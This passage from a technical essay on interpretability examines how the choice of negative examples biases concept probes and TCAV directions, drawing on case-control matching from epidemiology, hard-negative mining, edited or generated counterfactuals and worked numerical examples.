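The mismatch is greatest for textures. Broden takes many of its texture examples from the Describable Textures Dataset, where the texture typically fills the picture, while random negatives are ordinary photographs. A close-up of striped cloth differs from a photograph of a street in its stripes, but it also shows one surface instead of several objects, has no horizon and little depth, and has the same pattern from edge to edge. Colours have this problem too. In their ImageNet experiments, Pfau and colleagues followed Kim and colleagues in representing colours by patches of plain colour with added noise, which contain no objects.

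We can treat all these differences as a single confound, "close-up". Every positive example has it and almost no negative example does, so δ is close to 1, its maximum. If being a close-up shifts the activations as far as stripes do, but in a perpendicular direction, the difference of means points 45 degrees away from the stripes direction. A classifier that accounts for variation within each set cannot correct this, because neither set contains both close-ups and ordinary photographs.

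The directions for other textures contain the same unwanted close-up component. If stripes, dots and close-ups each add a vector of the same length, and the three vectors are perpendicular, the "striped" and "dotted" directions have a cosine of 0.5 even though the two textures have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues observe that the directions for related concepts are often far from perpendicular, which they consider natural. For textures, a shared close-up component would produce the same result.

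This makes a high TCAV score for stripes in zebras ambiguous. The network may respond to stripes, or to any repeated pattern that fills the frame. An analyst can investigate by computing the score for dots with the same random negatives. If dots also score high for zebras, the close-up component is a likely cause, although the network might respond to the dots themselves. Pfau and colleagues found a similar ambiguity with zigzags and leave open whether GoogLeNet uses zigzags to recognise zebras.

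Kim and colleagues' alternative, the relative CAV, removes the close-up component. To build one for stripes, the analyst uses dotted and meshed textures as the negative examples. All the pictures are then close-ups, so that component cancels. Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs in many of their experiments, so not all of the original TCAV results depend on random negatives. The drawback is that the direction becomes stripes minus the average of dots and meshes. In the example with perpendicular vectors of equal length, adding dots lowers the score by half as much as adding stripes raises it. A relative CAV is therefore suitable for testing whether zebras are more striped than dotted, but not for detecting stripes on a dotted background.

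The analyst can instead change the positives, so that both sets consist of ordinary photographs. Pfau and colleagues suggest representing "red" with the 100 photographs that have the strongest red channel in the data used to evaluate the network. They add that the concept sets must contain equal numbers of photographs from each class; otherwise the direction for red might partly represent fire engines.

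### Probes trained on false positives

Probes trained with random negatives can rely on context, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried to measure how much they do. In the experiment described earlier, probes trained on the first probes' false positives were almost as accurate as the first probes (74% against 81%). The researchers conclude that much of the first probes' accuracy comes from spurious correlations. The experiment supports this conclusion less strongly than it seems to, for several reasons.

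The false-positive horse probe was trained without any pictures labelled "horse", but it still received information about horses because its positive examples were selected using the scores of the original probe, which had learned from 50 labelled horses. If the original probe measured only the shape of a horse, with some noise, its false positives would include the cows and statues that look most like horses. A probe trained on those pictures would also respond to horse shape, and it could recognise real horses well above chance without using the background.

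Each false-positive probe also reused the original probe's 50 negatives, which raises the cosine between the two directions. If the positives, false positives and negatives were all random samples of the same size from one distribution, with means μ₁, μ₂ and μ₀, the two differences of means would be μ₁ − μ₀ and μ₂ − μ₀. Both contain the same chance deviation in μ₀, which accounts for half of the squared length of each, so in a space with many dimensions their cosine would be about 0.5. Real differences between the sets change this figure, and it applies only loosely to the logistic regression probes in the experiment, but zero is still the wrong baseline for the observed average of 0.62.

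Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compare it with the cosines between probes for different objects, the highest of which was 0.54, for "countertop" and "toilet". That comparison is fair only if those probes also shared their negatives. Drawing new negatives for the false-positive probe would remove the problem.

Some false positives may also show the object but lack a label for it. Even a few such pictures among the negatives matter, because the probe tends to select them. Suppose the original probe accepts 81% of pictures with a horse and 19% of those without. If 1% of the supposedly horse-free pictures contain an unlabelled horse, about 4% of the false positives do. If 5% contain one, 18% of the false positives do, or 9 of the 50 pictures. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues show examples of the false positives, and those for cars contain many roads and buildings, which suggests that context plays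 a part. The large drop in accuracy when the researchers put the objects in front of random scenes is better evidence that the probes rely on the background.

A more direct version of the experiment would choose the new positives by their content rather than by the original probe's scores, which could carry information about horse shape. A researcher could train a probe to separate pastures without horses from random photographs, then test it on photographs of horses. If the pasture probe recognised horses in pastures but not in stables, its accuracy would come from the setting.

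Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also used the false positives to repair probes. They subtracted from each original direction its component along the false-positive direction. After the subtraction, synthetic images generated to closely match the car probe's direction showed far less road and vegetation. But the subtraction also removes any real car features that the two directions share. They point out that it may work less well than adding such false positives to the negative examples and retraining the probe.

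## Matched distractors and the epidemiology of matching

A matched distractor is a real example that lacks the concept but otherwise resembles the positives. For a horse probe, it could be a photograph of an empty pasture or a cow behind a fence. In the additive model, grass drops out of the difference of means when it is equally common in both sets, so the task is to find negatives that match the positives and to show that they do. Epidemiologists have long done the same with groups of people. The applications to horse photographs below are extrapolations from their methods, not published results.

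### Who counts as a fair comparison

Wacholder, McLaughlin and colleagues (1992), in *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies. I. Principles*, start from the study base, the population that produced the cases. A control should be someone who would have entered the study as a case if they had developed the disease. For example, infertile men become cases only if they try to have children and seek medical help, so the controls should be men who would also seek help. Otherwise, anything associated with visiting doctors may appear linked to infertility.

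A negative picture passes this test if it would have been collected as a positive had it contained a horse. If the positives are the horse photographs in a hiking club's albums, the negatives should come from the same albums. Horse photographs have no source population of their own, but collecting both sets in the same way defines one.

Wacholder and colleagues' deconfounding principle concerns other causes of the disease. Researchers can adjust for the ones they have measured, and they should keep the rest as constant as possible, for instance by using siblings as controls, who share many genes. A fixed camera in a field offers something similar. Its pictures from before and after a horse walks in share the lens, the fence and many things nobody thought to list. (Editing the horse out of a picture goes one step further.)

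Under the principle of comparable accuracy, researchers should measure the exposure equally well in cases and controls. For a probe, this means using the same resolution, cropping and file compression for both sets of images.

A convenient control group can also introduce its own bias. Husbands of women at an infertility clinic would seek medical help as the cases did. But some of the wives have pelvic inflammatory disease, so sexually transmitted infections may be unusually common among these husbands. Photographs of cows have the same drawback when used as negatives for a horse probe. They show grass, as the horse photographs do, but they also show barns and milking equipment, so the probe's direction will point away from both.

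According to Wacholder, Silverman and colleagues (1992), in *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies. III. Design Options*, precision usually improves little beyond four controls per case. The same is true of the difference of means. If single examples vary equally in both sets, its variance is proportional to 1/n + 1/m for n positives and m negatives. With 50 positives, going from 50 to 200 negatives cuts the variance by 37.5%, and an unlimited number of negatives would cut what remains by only 20%. Beyond four negatives per positive, effort is better spent on closer matches or more positives.

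### Controls with the same symptoms

The test-negative design is the closest epidemiological model for a hard negative, which is a negative that is easy to mistake for a positive. Influenza researchers use it to compare patients who sought care for similar respiratory symptoms and took an influenza test. Those who test positive are the cases, and those who test negative are the controls.

Bucholc, O'Doherty and Bradley (2025), in *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness During the 2023/2024 Season*, applied the design to emergency hospital admissions in Northern Ireland. They compared 1,740 influenza cases with 628 controls who had tested negative for influenza but had another confirmed respiratory infection. They estimated that vaccination reduced the odds of influenza by 47.5%.

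The cases and controls had similar symptoms but differed in age and in when they were tested. Of the controls, 54% were under 18, compared with 19% of the cases. A third of the controls but only 2% of the cases were tested in October or November, when little influenza was circulating. Vaccination rates were almost equal, at 42% among controls and 41% among cases, so the raw counts give an effectiveness of only about 5%. Nearly all of the estimated benefit appeared after Bucholc and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, month and region.

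To build a test-negative set for horses, a researcher could search for "horse" in an image collection and separate the results that show a horse from those that don't. The pictures without a horse, such as empty paddocks, donkeys and statues, share whatever made the search return them. But the influenza figures suggest that this may not be enough. Statues often stand in town squares, for example, so the negatives may still contain much less grass than the positives, and the researcher has to check for such differences.

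### Matching and checking the balance

Exact matching pairs each positive with a negative that has the same value on every listed confound. This quickly becomes impractical as the list grows, because ten yes-or-no confounds have 1,024 possible combinations. Confounds measured on a scale, such as the share of the picture that grass covers, rarely match exactly.

Coarsened exact matching divides such a scale into a few bins, matches exactly on the bins and discards whatever has no partner. *Post-matching analysis after coarsened exact matching* explains that coarser bins keep more data but worsen the balance, because they leave more variation inside each bin. If one bin runs from 10% to 50% grass, the horse pictures in it may average 40% and their partners 20%.

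Propensity-score matching reduces the confounds to a single number. In medicine, this is a patient's probability of receiving the treatment, given characteristics measured beforehand. For a probe, it would be the probability that a picture shows a horse, predicted from grass, fences and the other listed confounds. Two pictures with the same score can differ, for example if one has a fence and the other a rider, but the differences even out over many pairs if the prediction model is correct. *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups* (Austin, 2009) stresses that the results are valid only if the matched groups have similar characteristics, which researchers have to verify.

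The usual check is the standardised difference, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread within the groups. A yes-or-no confound with rate p has variance p(1 − p), so

d = (p1 − p0) / √([p1(1 − p1) + p0(1 − p0)] / 2)

If grass appears in 80% of the horse photographs and 10% of the random ones, the variances are 0.16 and 0.09. Their average is 0.125, and the square root of that is 0.354, so d = 0.7 / 0.354 = 1.98. *The President’s Malaria Initiative contributed to reducing malaria burden in sub-Saharan Africa*, a study of American malaria aid, treats any value above 0.1 as a serious imbalance. The value for the random negatives is about 20 times that limit.

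The limit is strict for small sets. If 40 of 50 horse pictures show grass, a negative set with grass in 38 of 50 pictures is within the limit (d = 0.097), but one with grass in 37 exceeds it (d = 0.14). Two random samples of 50 from the same albums would differ by more than the limit over half the time, so a researcher has to set the number of grass pictures in the negative set rather than sample at random.

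The standardised difference also predicts the tilt of a direction imperfectly, because the tilt depends on the raw gap δ and on how strongly the network represents the confound. A confound present in 2% of the positives and none of the negatives has d = 0.2 but hardly moves the difference of means. Grass present in 80% of the positives and 76% of the negatives passes the check, but if grass moved the activations three times as far as a horse does, the direction would still tilt by about 7 degrees.

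### A procedure for probes

Put together, these methods suggest the following steps.

1. List the confounds. Look through the positives and a random sample from the same source, and note what is more common in one than in the other.
2. Measure them without the activations under study, using human labels, file data or, for text, word counts and topic tags. The same person or program should label both sets.
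3. Match on the few confounds that are likely to matter most.
4. Publish a balance table with the rates and standardised differences before and after matching.
5. Fit the probe, with the same method and number of negatives as for any random set it will be compared with.
6. Report the positives that found no match.

An invented balance table for 50 pictures in each set, matched on grass and fences, could look like this.

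| Confound | Horses | Random negatives | d | Matched negatives | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.98 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Fence | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Person | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.34 | 0.12 |

Matching corrected the imbalance in grass and fences but left too few people among the negatives, whereas random selection had left too many. The researcher can swap a few pictures and recompute the table. This requires no access to the network, so nobody can keep adjusting the negatives until the probe gives the result they want.

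Step 3 specifies "few" because each extra confound reduces the number of available matches. Mansournia, Jewell and Greenland (2018), in *Case–control matching*, advise epidemiologists to match on age, sex and perhaps one other important factor, and to handle weak confounders in the analysis. Finding matches also takes effort. If 10% of the photographs in an album show grass, a researcher needs about 400 of them to find 40 with grass. An automatic tagger could screen thousands of pictures first, so that a person would check only the promising ones. Wacholder and colleagues describe a similar approach in two-stage studies, which collect cheap information on everyone and expensive information on a subset.

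The unmatched positives in step 6 are easy to overlook. Suppose ten of the 50 horse pictures come from races, and the albums contain no pictures of a racecourse without horses. Dropping the ten race pictures balances the sets, but the direction then represents horses in fields and stables. If the researcher keeps them, the direction also reflects the presence of a racecourse. Either choice can be reasonable, but readers need to know which one the researcher made.

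### Why case-control studies need a further adjustment

In a case-control study, matching on age does not by itself remove confounding by age. Pearce (2016), in *Analysis of matched case-control studies*, shows this with an invented population in which exposure doubles the odds of disease at every age, and older people are more often ill but less often exposed.

| Group | Young, exposed | Young, unexposed | Old, exposed | Old, unexposed | Odds ratio ignoring age |
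|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 80 | 10 | 100 | 200 | |
| Random controls | 156 | 39 | 39 | 156 | 0.86 |
| Age-matched controls | 72 | 18 | 60 | 240 | 1.68 |

The odds ratio is the ratio of exposed to unexposed people among the cases divided by the same ratio among the controls. With random controls, the exposure looks protective. Matching moves the estimate to 1.68, closer to the true value of 2 but still too low. Calculating the ratio separately for young and old people gives 2.00 with either random or matched controls.

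This happens because matching equalised age between cases and controls overall, but not among people with the same exposure. Among exposed people, 44% of cases are young, compared with 55% of matched controls. Mansournia and colleagues describe the result as the original confounding plus a selection bias from choosing controls by age. Wan, Sutcliffe and colleagues (2024) argue in *Does matching introduce confounding or selection bias* that this account may be inaccurate for exactly matched designs. Under either account, the analysis in Pearce's example has to control for age.

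For a difference of means, matching the negatives is enough. The right comparison here is with a cohort study rather than a case-control study, because a picture's content causes the activations. The horse corresponds to the exposure and the activations to the outcome. Researchers collect positive examples the way they collect cases, but causally these examples resemble exposed people. In a cohort study, researchers choose unexposed people who resemble the exposed ones and then compare their outcomes. Mansournia and colleagues say that matching in a cohort can prevent confounding because it balances the confounder across the exposure groups. Setting p1 = p0 does this, and the term (p1 − p0)·b becomes zero.

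Logistic regression does run in the case-control direction, since it predicts the label from the activations. When the horse and grass directions overlap, its weights tilt away from the horse direction a even with matched negatives. The epidemiologist's remedy works here as well. The researcher gives the classifier the grass label N as an extra input next to the activations h. If the noise in the additive model is normal and equal in all directions, with variance σ², the log-odds of a horse are

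a · (h − m − N·b) / σ² + a term that depends only on N

The weights on the activations now point exactly along a, and the weight on the grass label accounts for everything else about grass. In theory this also works with random negatives, but a random set contains few pictures with grass and no horse, so matching improves precision, as it does in a case-control study. The adjustment corrects the probe's direction, but if a and b overlap, a score computed from w · h alone, without the grass label, still rises with grass.

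### Overmatching

Wacholder and colleagues use "overmatching" to mean matching that causes bias or wastes data. Their example of bias is a study of whether oestrogen causes cancer of the womb lining. Oestrogen can first cause hyperplasia, an overgrowth of the lining. If the researchers match cases and controls on hyperplasia, they compare only women who are alike in a consequence of oestrogen, so they miss much of its effect.

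Matching negatives on stripes removes the stripes from a zebra probe. Suppose a zebra adds s + r to the activations, where s comes from the stripes and r from everything else. Comparing zebras with random negatives that have no stripes gives s + r, while comparing them with equally striped negatives gives r, roughly a horse with a short mane. Close-ups of striped cloth may be more striped than the zebras, and using them as negatives then makes the probe's score fall when stripes appear. *Not always towards the null* makes the related point that, in epidemiology, adjusting for an intermediate step does not always shrink the estimated effect. A balance table cannot settle whether stripes belong to the concept, because that is a decision about meaning. Striped negatives are a good choice for telling zebras from other striped things, but anyone who calls the result the direction for "zebra" should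 say that the negatives were striped.

The network's own activations are the worst thing to match on, because they contain the concept. In the additive model, a picture without a horse can have the same activations as a horse picture only if its noise resembles *a*. Perfect matches would make the two means equal, so the difference between them would give no direction. Using a different network to find near neighbours reduces the problem but does not remove it, since that network probably represents horses too.

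Near neighbours may also fail to differ in the intended way. *From "What-If" to "What-Is"* (2026), which trains a system to decode what people see from brain scans, points out that a random caption is often easy to reject based on the general scene. But the nearest caption according to CLIP, a network that places images and text in a common space, may not contradict the picture. For example, "a horse in a field" and "an animal grazing" are close, and both can be true of the same picture.

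Overmatching can also waste data without causing bias. Yellow fingers are a sign of smoking but do not cause lung cancer, so matching on them leaves little difference in smoking to study. Matching photographs on a hashtag such as "equestrian" could waste data in the same way. Few pictures with that hashtag lack a horse, so matching on it would discard most of the positives. The benefit would be small because the hashtag is not part of the network's input.

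### One concept against a named rival

A relative CAV, such as stripes against dots and meshes, is an extreme form of matching in which every negative shows a named rival concept. For brown hair against black hair, another example from Kim and colleagues, the difference of means is c − d, where c is what brown hair adds and d is what black hair adds.

The relative direction c − d cannot distinguish an input with neither concept from one with both. If c (brown hair) and d (black hair) are perpendicular and of length 1, brown hair scores 1, black hair scores −1, and a bald head and a head with both colours each score 0. TCAV scores also have to be read differently, because a class's sensitivity to the relative direction is its sensitivity to c minus its sensitivity to d. A positive value can mean that black hair lowers the class score and brown hair has no effect.

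A varied set of matched distractors gives a direction closer to the concept than a single well-chosen rival does. If k rivals are equally common, and their vectors and c are all perpendicular to each other and equally long, the negatives contribute the average of the k rival vectors. The angle between the resulting direction and c is then 45 degrees for one rival, 35 for two and about 18 for ten.

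Researchers who study language models sometimes create a relative direction unintentionally. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) builds probes from positive sentences and negatives that are close in meaning but lack the concept, and it keeps only pairs whose labels several models agree on. For some concepts, however, the negatives come from the opposite pole. A cold-weather passage used as a negative for "hot" is still about temperature, so temperature cancels out and only the contrast between hot and cold remains. *Geometric Evolution Maps* notes that a probe can separate such pairs perfectly, so its accuracy does not reveal the problem.

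### Hard-negative mining

Hard-negative mining uses the probe's own false positives as distractors. The researcher trains a probe with random negatives, runs it on more pictures without the concept, adds those it misclassifies to the negative set, and trains again.

Suppose that grass appears in 10% of the random streets and rooms, the noise is normal with a variance of 0.125, and the threshold is halfway between the average scores of the two sets. In the additive model, about 60% of the false positives then show grass. If the researcher adds as many false positives to the negative set as there were original negatives, the tilt of the difference of means falls from 35 to about 21 degrees. The main advantage of the method is that no one has to name grass as a confound.

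But mining uses the probe to select pictures by their activations, so it is also a mild form of overmatching. Some false positives have no grass and were selected because their noise resembled a horse. In the same calculation, these false positives shorten the horse part of the direction by 22%. Real collections also contain donkeys and unlabelled horses, whose share of the mined pictures probably grows with each round as the probe produces fewer false positives on plain meadows. A person should therefore check the mined pictures before using them, and a balance table should show which confounds the pictures changed.

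Researchers can also write hard negatives themselves. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, studied whether a model still represents a concept after an instruction not to mention it. For 17 concepts, they assembled 408 positive sentences, 408 matched negatives that keep the context, and 170 hard negatives. For "white bear", a matched negative describes a seal on a frozen shoreline, while one hard negative describes an "arctic predator" searching near the shore.

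That predator could easily be a polar bear, and the same library lists "predator associated with sea ice" as an indirect description of the white bear. A probe trained on such labels learns partly to distinguish naming the animal from describing it. This probably lowered the scores for prompts that only describe the forbidden concept, so it does not explain the raised scores that Ramnauth and Scassellati found for them. It would matter more to someone using the probe to detect veiled references.

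### Few direct comparisons

Even in 2025 and 2026, it is hard to find studies that train probes for the same concept with both random and matched negatives and report both results. Ramnauth and Scassellati report an average AUROC of 0.86 or 0.92, depending on how they combine the tokens, but no figure for random negatives. *Geometric Evolution Maps* specifies a test with human-written examples and a control set in the same style of language, but does not run it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest hard-negative mining as future work.

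Comparing matched and unmatched negatives directly would take little work. The researcher would keep the positives, the training method and the number of negatives fixed, change only how the negatives were chosen, and score new pictures that cover every combination of horse and grass. In the additive model with overlapping directions, matching cut the effect of grass from 83% to 30% of the effect of a horse. If the drop were much smaller in a real network, matching would not be worth the trouble there.

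The closest existing evidence comes from Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, who trained a different kind of probe using outlines of the objects. Their network's activations form a grid over the picture, and the probe had to predict which grid positions contain the object. The grass beside a horse thus served as a negative with the same light, camera and scene. This probe was less accurate than logistic regression on whole pictures when tested on ordinary photographs (73% versus 85%), but more accurate on objects in front of random backgrounds (61% versus 57%). Both probes used the same weights at every position. The drop on ordinary photographs is what one would expect from a probe that had lost some helpful background cues. However, the gain on random backgrounds is small, and it may not be due to the matching, because the training objective changed along with the negatives.

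## Synthetic counterfactuals as negative examples

A synthetic counterfactual is a copy of a positive example that a person or program has edited to remove the concept and, ideally, nothing else. For a horse probe, it could be a photograph of a horse with the horse replaced by grass. A matched distractor, by contrast, resembles the positives only in the respects that someone thought to match.

In the additive model, the original has activations m + a + N·b + noise and the copy has m + N·b + noise, so subtracting the copy from the original leaves a plus noise. The grass, the fence, the weather and the camera cancel because they are the same in both pictures, even if nobody listed them. Averaging these differences gives the ordinary difference of means, but more precisely than with unrelated negatives. If 90% of the variation in the activations comes from the scene, 50 pairs give the same precision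 as 500 positives and 500 unrelated negatives.

Even perfect pairs do not remove the overlap between the network's horse and grass directions, and they give only an average effect over the surroundings they contain.

### The trace of the edit

Real edits also leave traces, such as a smooth patch where the horse used to be. Let e be the vector that editing adds to the activations. If the researcher edits only the negatives, the paired difference is a − e. When a and e are perpendicular unit vectors, this direction is 45 degrees from a, and pictures score as follows, ignoring everything the pair shares.

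| Picture | Score along a − e |
|---|---|
| Original, with horse | 1 |
| Edited, without horse | −1 |
| Original, without horse | 0 |
| Edited, with horse | 0 |

The training set contains only untouched photographs of horses and photographs with the horse inpainted out, so the probe seems to work perfectly. But an untouched photograph of an empty meadow lands exactly on the threshold. A classifier cannot learn to ignore the trace of inpainting, because it appears in every negative and no positive. The probe still ranks untouched photographs correctly unless a natural feature resembles the trace. For example, if the network represents inpainting as blur, blurry photographs of horses will score too low.

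Editing both members of the pair removes e from their difference. The researcher can give the positive a placebo edit, which changes neither the concept nor the confound. An example is painting out a patch of grass next to the horse and filling it in with the same program. Both pictures then contain e, so it cancels and the difference is a. This works only if the two edits leave the same trace. If the placebo leaves 40% of it, the difference is a − 0.6e, which is still tilted 31 degrees from a, so the placebo should alter about as much of the picture as the real edit does.

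A probe trained to distinguish placebo-edited pictures from untouched ones also shows how easily editing can be detected from the network's activations. The probe's direction can be compared with the horse direction.

### Rewriting text

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable. Each rewrite was meant to make the opinion of one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or absent, and to leave everything else unchanged. The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five workers then labelled the opinions in each text, and for 99% of the edits the majority label matched the intended one.

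That figure shows that the intended change happened, but not that the rest of the text stayed the same. The share of characters that differ between an original and its edit has peaks around 0.28 and 0.77, so some workers replaced most of the text. Workers often hid an opinion by deleting it, which made the text shorter. In one pair, the version without an opinion on the food is the fragment "I liked the restaurant a lot," with the comma still at the end. Another edit was meant to remove a negative opinion of the ambiance, but it changed "We hated our afternoon" to "We loved our afternoon", and the overall rating rose from one star to five. A direction built from such pairs would partly represent general approval.

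Abraham and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could tell which of the ten most productive workers wrote a text. It was right 14% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, which suggests that individual styles are faint. The test doesn't show whether edited texts differ from originals as a group, which matters when originals are used as positives and edits as negatives. Pairing two edited versions of the same review, which the collection allows, largely avoids this problem.

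The collection also gives some idea of how well a matched distractor can replace an edit. As a baseline, Abraham and colleagues swapped each review for a different real review with the same four aspect opinions as the edited version, as predicted by a classifier. They compared how this swap and the edit changed a sentiment model's output. For a BERT-based model that predicted star ratings, the average cosine distance between the two changes was 0.61, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated. The baseline still did better than most of the explanation methods they tested. The 0.61 figure measures how much single pairs differ, and averaging over many pairs would bring the matched reviews closer to the edits.

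Language models make rewriting easier. Klein used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to edit text for testing finished probes, but the same procedure could supply training pairs. For product reviews, the model proposed phrase replacements that would add or remove a negation or a reference to the writer. A program then made exactly those replacements. It used a word list to check that the attribute had changed, and also checked that no more than 35% of the words differed and that the length was stable.

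Such small edits can still change the strength of an opinion. Replacing "not good" with "bad" strengthens it, while replacing "one-of-a-kind" with "not ordinary" weakens it. Two other language models evaluated a sample of the edits that had passed every check, and rated 12% and 22% of the negation edits as wrong. An edit counted as wrong if it changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or if it broke the text.

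A researcher can also rewrite a text twice, first to remove the concept and then to restore it. *RATE* (2024), a study of the reward models that score language models' answers, uses such rewrites of rewrites and describes its counterfactuals as imperfect. Pairing the two rewrites means that both texts are machine-written, so any style the rewriting model adds to both should cancel out.

### Checking the edits

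Klein had two language models judge every pair. The judges received the two texts in random order and were not told which one was edited or what was supposed to change. They reported whether the target concept and the edited attribute were the same in both texts, and whether fluency or anything else had changed. For product reviews, the word list was used instead of the judges to check the edited attribute, and the judges also had to rate the strength of the opinion as unchanged. An edit counted only if both judges accepted it.

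| Edit | Pairs judged | Accepted by both |
|---|---|---|
| Gender in biographies | 1,561 | 93% |
| First person in product reviews | 1,083 | 68% |
| Negation in product reviews | 1,427 | 58% |
| Opinion of the food in restaurant reviews | 210 | 41% |
| Muslim or LGBTQ terms replaced in online comments | 762 | 13% |

Most of the restaurant edits failed, even though they come from the human-written collection, where nearly all edits met their goal. The online comments had the worst results because replacing the group often changes the claim. In a sentence about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple, for example, making the couple straight also changes what the baker did, so the attribute cannot be edited on its own.

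Klein then tested the judges on 529 restaurant pairs with human labels. Of the edits the judges accepted, 94% were correct, compared with 83% of all edits, but they also rejected half of the correct ones. In a second test, Klein planted errors in edits that had already passed. The two judges both accepted reversed opinions in at most 8% of cases and stronger or weaker opinions in at most 18%. Minor changes of fact passed in 52% to 88% of cases, partly because the acceptance rule tolerates them. One judge alone accepted 58% to 68% of the changes in strength, so a single judge would have been a poor filter for them.

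Filtering can also change what the direction represents. If the judges reject edits mainly where the concept is hard to separate from the rest of the text, the remaining pairs will mostly contain it in simple sentences where it is easy to edit out. Researchers should report the rejected pairs for the same reason they should report unmatched positives.

The placebo edits, which Klein made by replacing neutral words with synonyms, also need checking. In the biographies, the stricter judge found that 42% of them made the text less fluent, compared with 3% of the gender edits. If the judge is right, adding placebos to the other half of the pairs would introduce an imbalance in fluency. The restaurant reviews have the opposite mismatch, because swapping a few synonyms changes the text much less than a human rewrite does.

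### One template, many items

Templates avoid most problems of fluency and length. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) pairs a question asking whether c causes e with one asking whether e causes c, so the words are the same and only the roles change. It then trains a logistic regression probe to distinguish the two from a language model's activations. Both questions in a pair go into the same split, so the probe is never tested on a question whose partner was in its training data. However, the swap also changes how familiar the phrase is. "Smoking causes cancer" is a more common statement than "cancer causes smoking", so a probe could learn familiarity instead of causal direction.

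*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) uses even simpler pairs for 27 concepts, such as "accept" and "accepts" for a verb ending. It notes that pairs differing in just one concept are hard to construct in natural language.

Filling one template with hundreds of items makes the direction stable, but the direction might still differ in other wording. Suppose the concept adds a vector a in every template, plus a vector d that depends on the template. Pairs from one template then give a + d, however many items fill it, so two halves of the data can yield almost identical directions with the same error. If two templates have d vectors that are as long as a and perpendicular both to a and to each other, the directions they give have a cosine of only 0.5. Averaging over varied templates helps for the same reason as using varied rivals among matched distractors. Once each template has enough items,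 the number of templates matters more for finding a than the number of items.

Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, address this problem by learning a shared direction together with a perpendicular correction for each context. In one of their tasks, the concept is whether a subject is singular or plural, and the contexts are simple phrases such as "The grandfather" and longer ones such as "The grandfather that the father visits". The context strongly predicts the label during training, and the researchers weaken, remove or reverse that link during testing. They report that their method then measures concepts more accurately than standard probes, and that the shared direction also works in contexts absent from training. Their proof that the method finds the right shared direction assumes that the context-specific parts average to zero. The shared direction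 therefore depends on which contexts the researcher included, and the method needs more than one template.

### Editing and generating pictures

In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) removed objects from street scenes to find out which ones affect a self-driving model. They took 210 frames from a car's front camera, outlined the objects automatically, and had an image generator replace one object at a time with plausible background. This gave 3,062 pairs of original and edited frames. They used the pairs to compare the model's planned path and activations before and after each removal, but a researcher could also use them to build concept directions.

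Panda and colleagues argue that realistic filling lets them attribute changes in the output to the missing object rather than to rendering artefacts, but artefacts could still explain some of their results. Removing larger objects changed the path more, with a correlation of 0.25 between the object's area and the change. Large nearby vehicles matter more to a driver, but a larger filled area also contains more generated pixels, which could affect the path. Filling an equally large patch of empty road would help separate the two explanations.

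Replacing an image's background changes the confound while keeping the concept. A researcher could paste horses into a set of scenes as positives and cows into the same scenes as negatives. The scenery would then no longer distinguish the two classes, and neither would the cut edges if they look alike, but any features that horses and cows share wouldn't distinguish them either.

Some researchers generate the whole picture. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) compared directions from real and generated pictures of 41 concepts in four image classifiers. Each of three generators produced 200 pictures per concept. The average cosine between the real and generated directions was 0.54 for two generators and 0.59 for the third. For "cast iron" it was between 0.16 and 0.31. These figures may overstate how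 well the directions match, because both directions used the same negatives, which raises the cosine. The generated pictures of a concept also resembled each other more than the real ones did, with an average CLIP similarity of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.74 for the real pictures.

Astolfi and colleagues also told an image model to remove a concept from photographs and keep everything else as similar as possible. Some of these requests are nearly impossible, such as removing "sphere" from a picture of a golf ball. They checked the removals by measuring how much the concept's importance score and the classifier's confidence in the object fell. The two drops had a rank correlation of 0.66, which they take as a sign of success. But an edit that damages the whole picture could also lower both numbers. A placebo request to remove something irrelevant would show how much of the drop comes from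 editing alone.

### Synthetic worlds with known attributes

A program that draws every picture from scratch leaves no traces of editing and records every attribute exactly. Nicolson and colleagues generated Elements, their dataset of coloured shapes, this way. The program sets each shape's colour, brightness, size, outline, texture, texture shift and position.

They trained networks on three versions of the dataset to see when directions become entangled, meaning that the direction for one concept also represents another. When colours and shapes varied independently, the directions for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the similarity was positive but small. When red and triangles always occurred together, the two directions were almost as similar as two directions for the same concept.

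This entanglement could come from the network or from the probe's examples, because if the examples follow the same rule as the training pictures, every red positive also contains a triangle. With a synthetic dataset, the researcher can separate these two sources by training the network on pictures in which red and triangles always occur together, then building the probe from pictures in which they vary independently.

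Nicolson and colleagues also found negative cosines between the directions for different colours. They conclude that the network has learned that a shape cannot have two colours, so that "red" includes "not blue". But the choice of negatives can produce negative cosines too. If each picture shows one shape in red, green or blue, and the three colours add perpendicular vectors of equal length, then the network represents the colours independently. Yet with the other two colours as negatives, the directions for red and blue have a cosine of −0.5. A shape must have some colour, so even a perfect edit that removes red has to replace it with another colour.

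Nicolson and colleagues faced the same choice in their study of skin lesions, which used real photographs. With random negatives, probes for medical concepts reached only 50% to 65% accuracy. With pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to 60% to 75%. But the direction for regular blood vessels was then more similar to the one for irregular blood vessels than to any other, which they take as evidence that the directions do not represent their concepts. They suspect that the shared negatives caused this similarity. Another possible explanation is that both directions largely represent visible blood vessels, since the negatives have none. To isolate regularity, an editor would have to make the vessels irregular instead of erasing them.

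A concept's direction can also encode where the concept appears in the image. Nicolson and colleagues built one direction from pictures with stripes on the left and another from pictures with stripes on the right, and tested both on a network trained to recognise "striped triangles on the left". The left-hand direction had a high TCAV score, while the right-hand one often did not differ significantly from random directions. If an editor only removes pedestrians from the right-hand pavement, the resulting direction may likewise encode "pedestrian on the right". Mirroring half the image pairs would prevent this.

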